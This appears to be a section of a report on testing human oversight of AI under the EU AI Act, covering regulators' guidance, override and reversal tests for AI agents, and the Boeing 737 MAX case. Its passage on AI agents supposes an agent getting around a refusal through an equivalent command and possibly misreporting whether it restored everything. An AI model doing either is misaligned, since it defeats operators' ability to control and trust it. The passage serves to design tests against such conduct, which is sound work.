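A standard could require documents, measurements of behaviour, or both. In a 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues place these options on a scale from simple checklists to empirical tests.

An auditor with a checklist might ask whether staff have learned about automation bias and had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, and different auditors should reach similar answers. But an organisation can tick every item while its operators accept every AI recommendation. Longer lists don't solve this problem, because there is no obvious limit to the skills, working hours and screen features they could cover.

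In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period, and the tester records whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. The results are direct evidence of whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues give several reasons why such tests may be too demanding. An organisation needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret the study, a result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

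Testing 50 operators on 40 cases each, at ten minutes a case, would take roughly 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks for one person. If half the cases contain wrong recommendations, the test produces 1,000 responses to wrong advice. If those responses are independent, the 95% interval for the team's deferral resistance is about three percentage points either side of the estimate. A large bank could spare the staff time. For the same precision, a firm with three operators would need each of them to judge about 667 cases, which would take each operator nearly three weeks.

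Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear but misleading result. An auditor who asked only whether Robodebt's staff had the power to override debt notices would have seen no need to look further. It would be safer to decide which systems need an empirical test based on how much harm a wrong decision can do.

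The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Having a competent person with an override button would not have protected applicants from the unfair system, and a checklist would miss this.

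Laux and Ruschemeier call an empirical test of every oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will prescribe something so expensive. They propose that standards refer to the current state of research, possibly with a checklist verified by psychologists. The requirements could then change as evidence accumulates, without an amendment to the Act. But small providers would have to work out how to comply from research that is divided and changing quickly.

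### What regulators recommend

Regulators have been more willing than lawmakers to suggest planting errors, though they disagree about where to plant them.

In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later in training. In one example, the AI proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose.

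AESIA would allow the error-planting mode only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. That avoids the risk to patients, but operators who know about the test will probably take more care. The guide has no pass mark and no separate score for how operators handle correct outputs, so a doctor who changed every dose, including the correct ones, could look vigilant.

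The UK's regulator, the ICO, suggests something closer to a hidden test. *Human review*, part of its audit material, lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option organisations may consider. The wording is odd, since it describes providing deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means the tester waits for a reviewer to disagree and then tries to talk them out of it, which would test whether they keep a correct judgement under pressure. The ICO may instead mean that the tester supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, which is much like injecting a case with a wrong recommendation. An organisation using this test should decide which ability it wants to measure.

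The ICO treats mystery shopping as optional. The measures it expects include a log of overrides with reasons, manageable caseloads, and reviewers independent enough to influence senior decisions. It also expects a written test plan with a sampling method, sample size and target accuracy. But that plan concerns errors in the AI's outputs, so an organisation could follow it carefully without learning whether its reviewers resist wrong advice.

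On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions, together with its findings on recruitment. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, the draft requires active human involvement and says reviewers should understand the system's logic, limits and risks. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens before there is a case to decide. The draft also calls for ways to diagnose quality problems and check that systems work properly. Covington's summary doesn't mention a behavioural test of reviewers. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026.

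The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, recommends regular external audits that examine how far operators depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly treats this figure as a reason to ask more questions, since it doesn't show what the officers would have decided without the recommendations.

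The EDPS suggests using "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies or short questions about the current situation, to keep operators alert between audits. These checkpoints also produce data on attention over time. Interrupting operators with a question is a weaker test than a hidden case, because it alerts them that something may be wrong.

### Testing that an override takes effect

None of these behavioural tests proves that an override changes the outcome. In a benefits office, a separate test of that could run as follows:

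1. Create a fictional claim for which the AI proposes "decline".
2. Log in with an ordinary reviewer's permissions and enter "approve".
3. Check that the payment file, the letter to the claimant and every connected database show the approval.
4. Let the overnight processing run and have the AI score the claim again.
5. Check that the approval still stands and that the log contains both the AI's proposal and the reviewer's decision.

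A test that ends at step 2 would miss the batch process that quietly restores the original decision. It would also miss subtler failures, such as the office paying the claim but leaving a fraud marker on the claimant's record that raises the risk score of the next claim. The tester should therefore submit a second claim for the same fictional person and check whether the overridden recommendation still affects it.

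The office should repeat the test with the most junior account that is supposed to have override powers, and with an override in the other direction, from "approve" to "decline". It should also test overrides under difficult conditions, such as when the AI is offline or two reviewers have opened the same claim. AESIA asks for records of both the proposed and the final action, and step 5 checks whether those records exist and match what happened.

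Disregarding a recommendation needs a separate test because the reviewer might not enter any response to it. The tester can try to complete a claim without opening the recommendation. If the reviewer has to click "accept" or "reject" to close the form, they can override the output but cannot disregard it.

### Testing reversal before harm occurs

Reversal adds a time limit. Suppose an AI cancels a hospital appointment and offers the slot to someone else after 30 minutes. A member of staff notices the mistake after ten minutes, takes five to decide what to do and needs another 20 to restore the booking. Every function worked, but the slot has gone. For a reversal to succeed,

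$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{undo}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the action until its damage becomes permanent. A software test usually measures only $t_{\text{undo}}$, because the tester already knows that something is wrong. Measuring the other two requires operators who don't know when the faulty action will occur.

The average time can be acceptable even when some reversals come too late. If the total time averages 20 minutes but exceeds 30 on one occasion in ten, a tenth of the patients lose their appointments. Showing that late reversals are rare takes many trials. If none of 300 independent trials is late, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but with only 30 trials that limit rises to about 10%.

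Sometimes an operator has too little time to intervene. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and according to The Parliament Magazine the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. The EDPS notes that the driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Her distraction explains why she didn't notice the danger herself, but no one could have responded to an alert that late. AESIA discourages having people review high-risk actions only afterwards, since the effects on someone's rights may be hard to undo.

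#### Actions by AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work. If it takes 20 actions a minute and the operator needs 90 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, it takes another 30 in the meantime. The tester therefore has to check both whether the agent halted and what happened after the operator pressed stop.

One way to test whether people can stop an AI agent and reverse its actions is to copy the relevant files and databases into an isolated environment, record their exact state and give the agent a realistic task. The tester then stops the agent at a randomly chosen moment. Any other agents it started, messages it queued and jobs it scheduled should stop too, and its passwords or access tokens should no longer work. The tester then reverses the agent's actions and compares the result with the original record, rather than relying on the agent to say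 whether it has restored everything.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. If the agent is changing the payment details on 5,000 claims and the operator stops it after 1,200, the office has records in two formats, and the next payment run may fail. Article 14(4)(e) requires a halt in a "safe state", so the tester should let the ordinary payment run go ahead after the stop and check that it works.

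Some actions can't be reversed. An office can restore a changed file from a backup and perhaps recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record that an agent emailed to a stranger. For such actions, the tester needs to check that the agent can't act without approval, or that the system delays the action long enough for someone to cancel it. A ten-minute delay helps only if operators notice the problem and cancel within that time, so the timing test still applies.

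The agent might also get around a refusal, for example by using a different command with the same effect. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate, and for a system that responds to its operator. The tester can refuse an action, let the agent continue its task, and check whether the forbidden result appears anyway. The test should cover several tasks because an agent that accepts a refusal once may not do so when the refused action is the easiest way to finish the job.

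### When the test leaves out the alarms

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a test of human intervention can give false reassurance. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down. False readings from a sensor made it do so repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement, and had tested this in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's test pilots experienced the unwanted nose-down movement, but Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. On the real flights, the same false reading also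 made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to interpret all of this at once while the nose kept dropping.

The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights, and on an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It recommended that safety assessments cover how all possible alerts and indications affect pilots' recognition and response. The EDPS cites the crashes as an example of work badly divided between people and machines. It emphasises poor transparency and training, which would have made the combination of alarms even harder to interpret.

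Boeing's test reproduced the effect of the fault but not the fault. An office makes the same mistake if it plants one wrong score on a quiet morning to test how reviewers would cope with a broken data feed. In a real breakdown, hundreds of claims might be scored high-risk overnight. Error messages would appear on several screens, the queue would grow and claimants would telephone. Reviewers might blame the wrong system, or accept scores they would normally question just to clear the backlog.

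A more realistic test would break the data feed in an isolated copy of the office's systems, so that reviewers face the resulting messages, calls and backlog as well as the wrong scores. The tester could randomly assign half the reviewers to this version and give the other half the same wrong scores alone. If reviewers given only the scores rejected 60% of the wrong ones and the others rejected 35%, the office would know that its usual tests overstate how well people would protect claimants during a breakdown.
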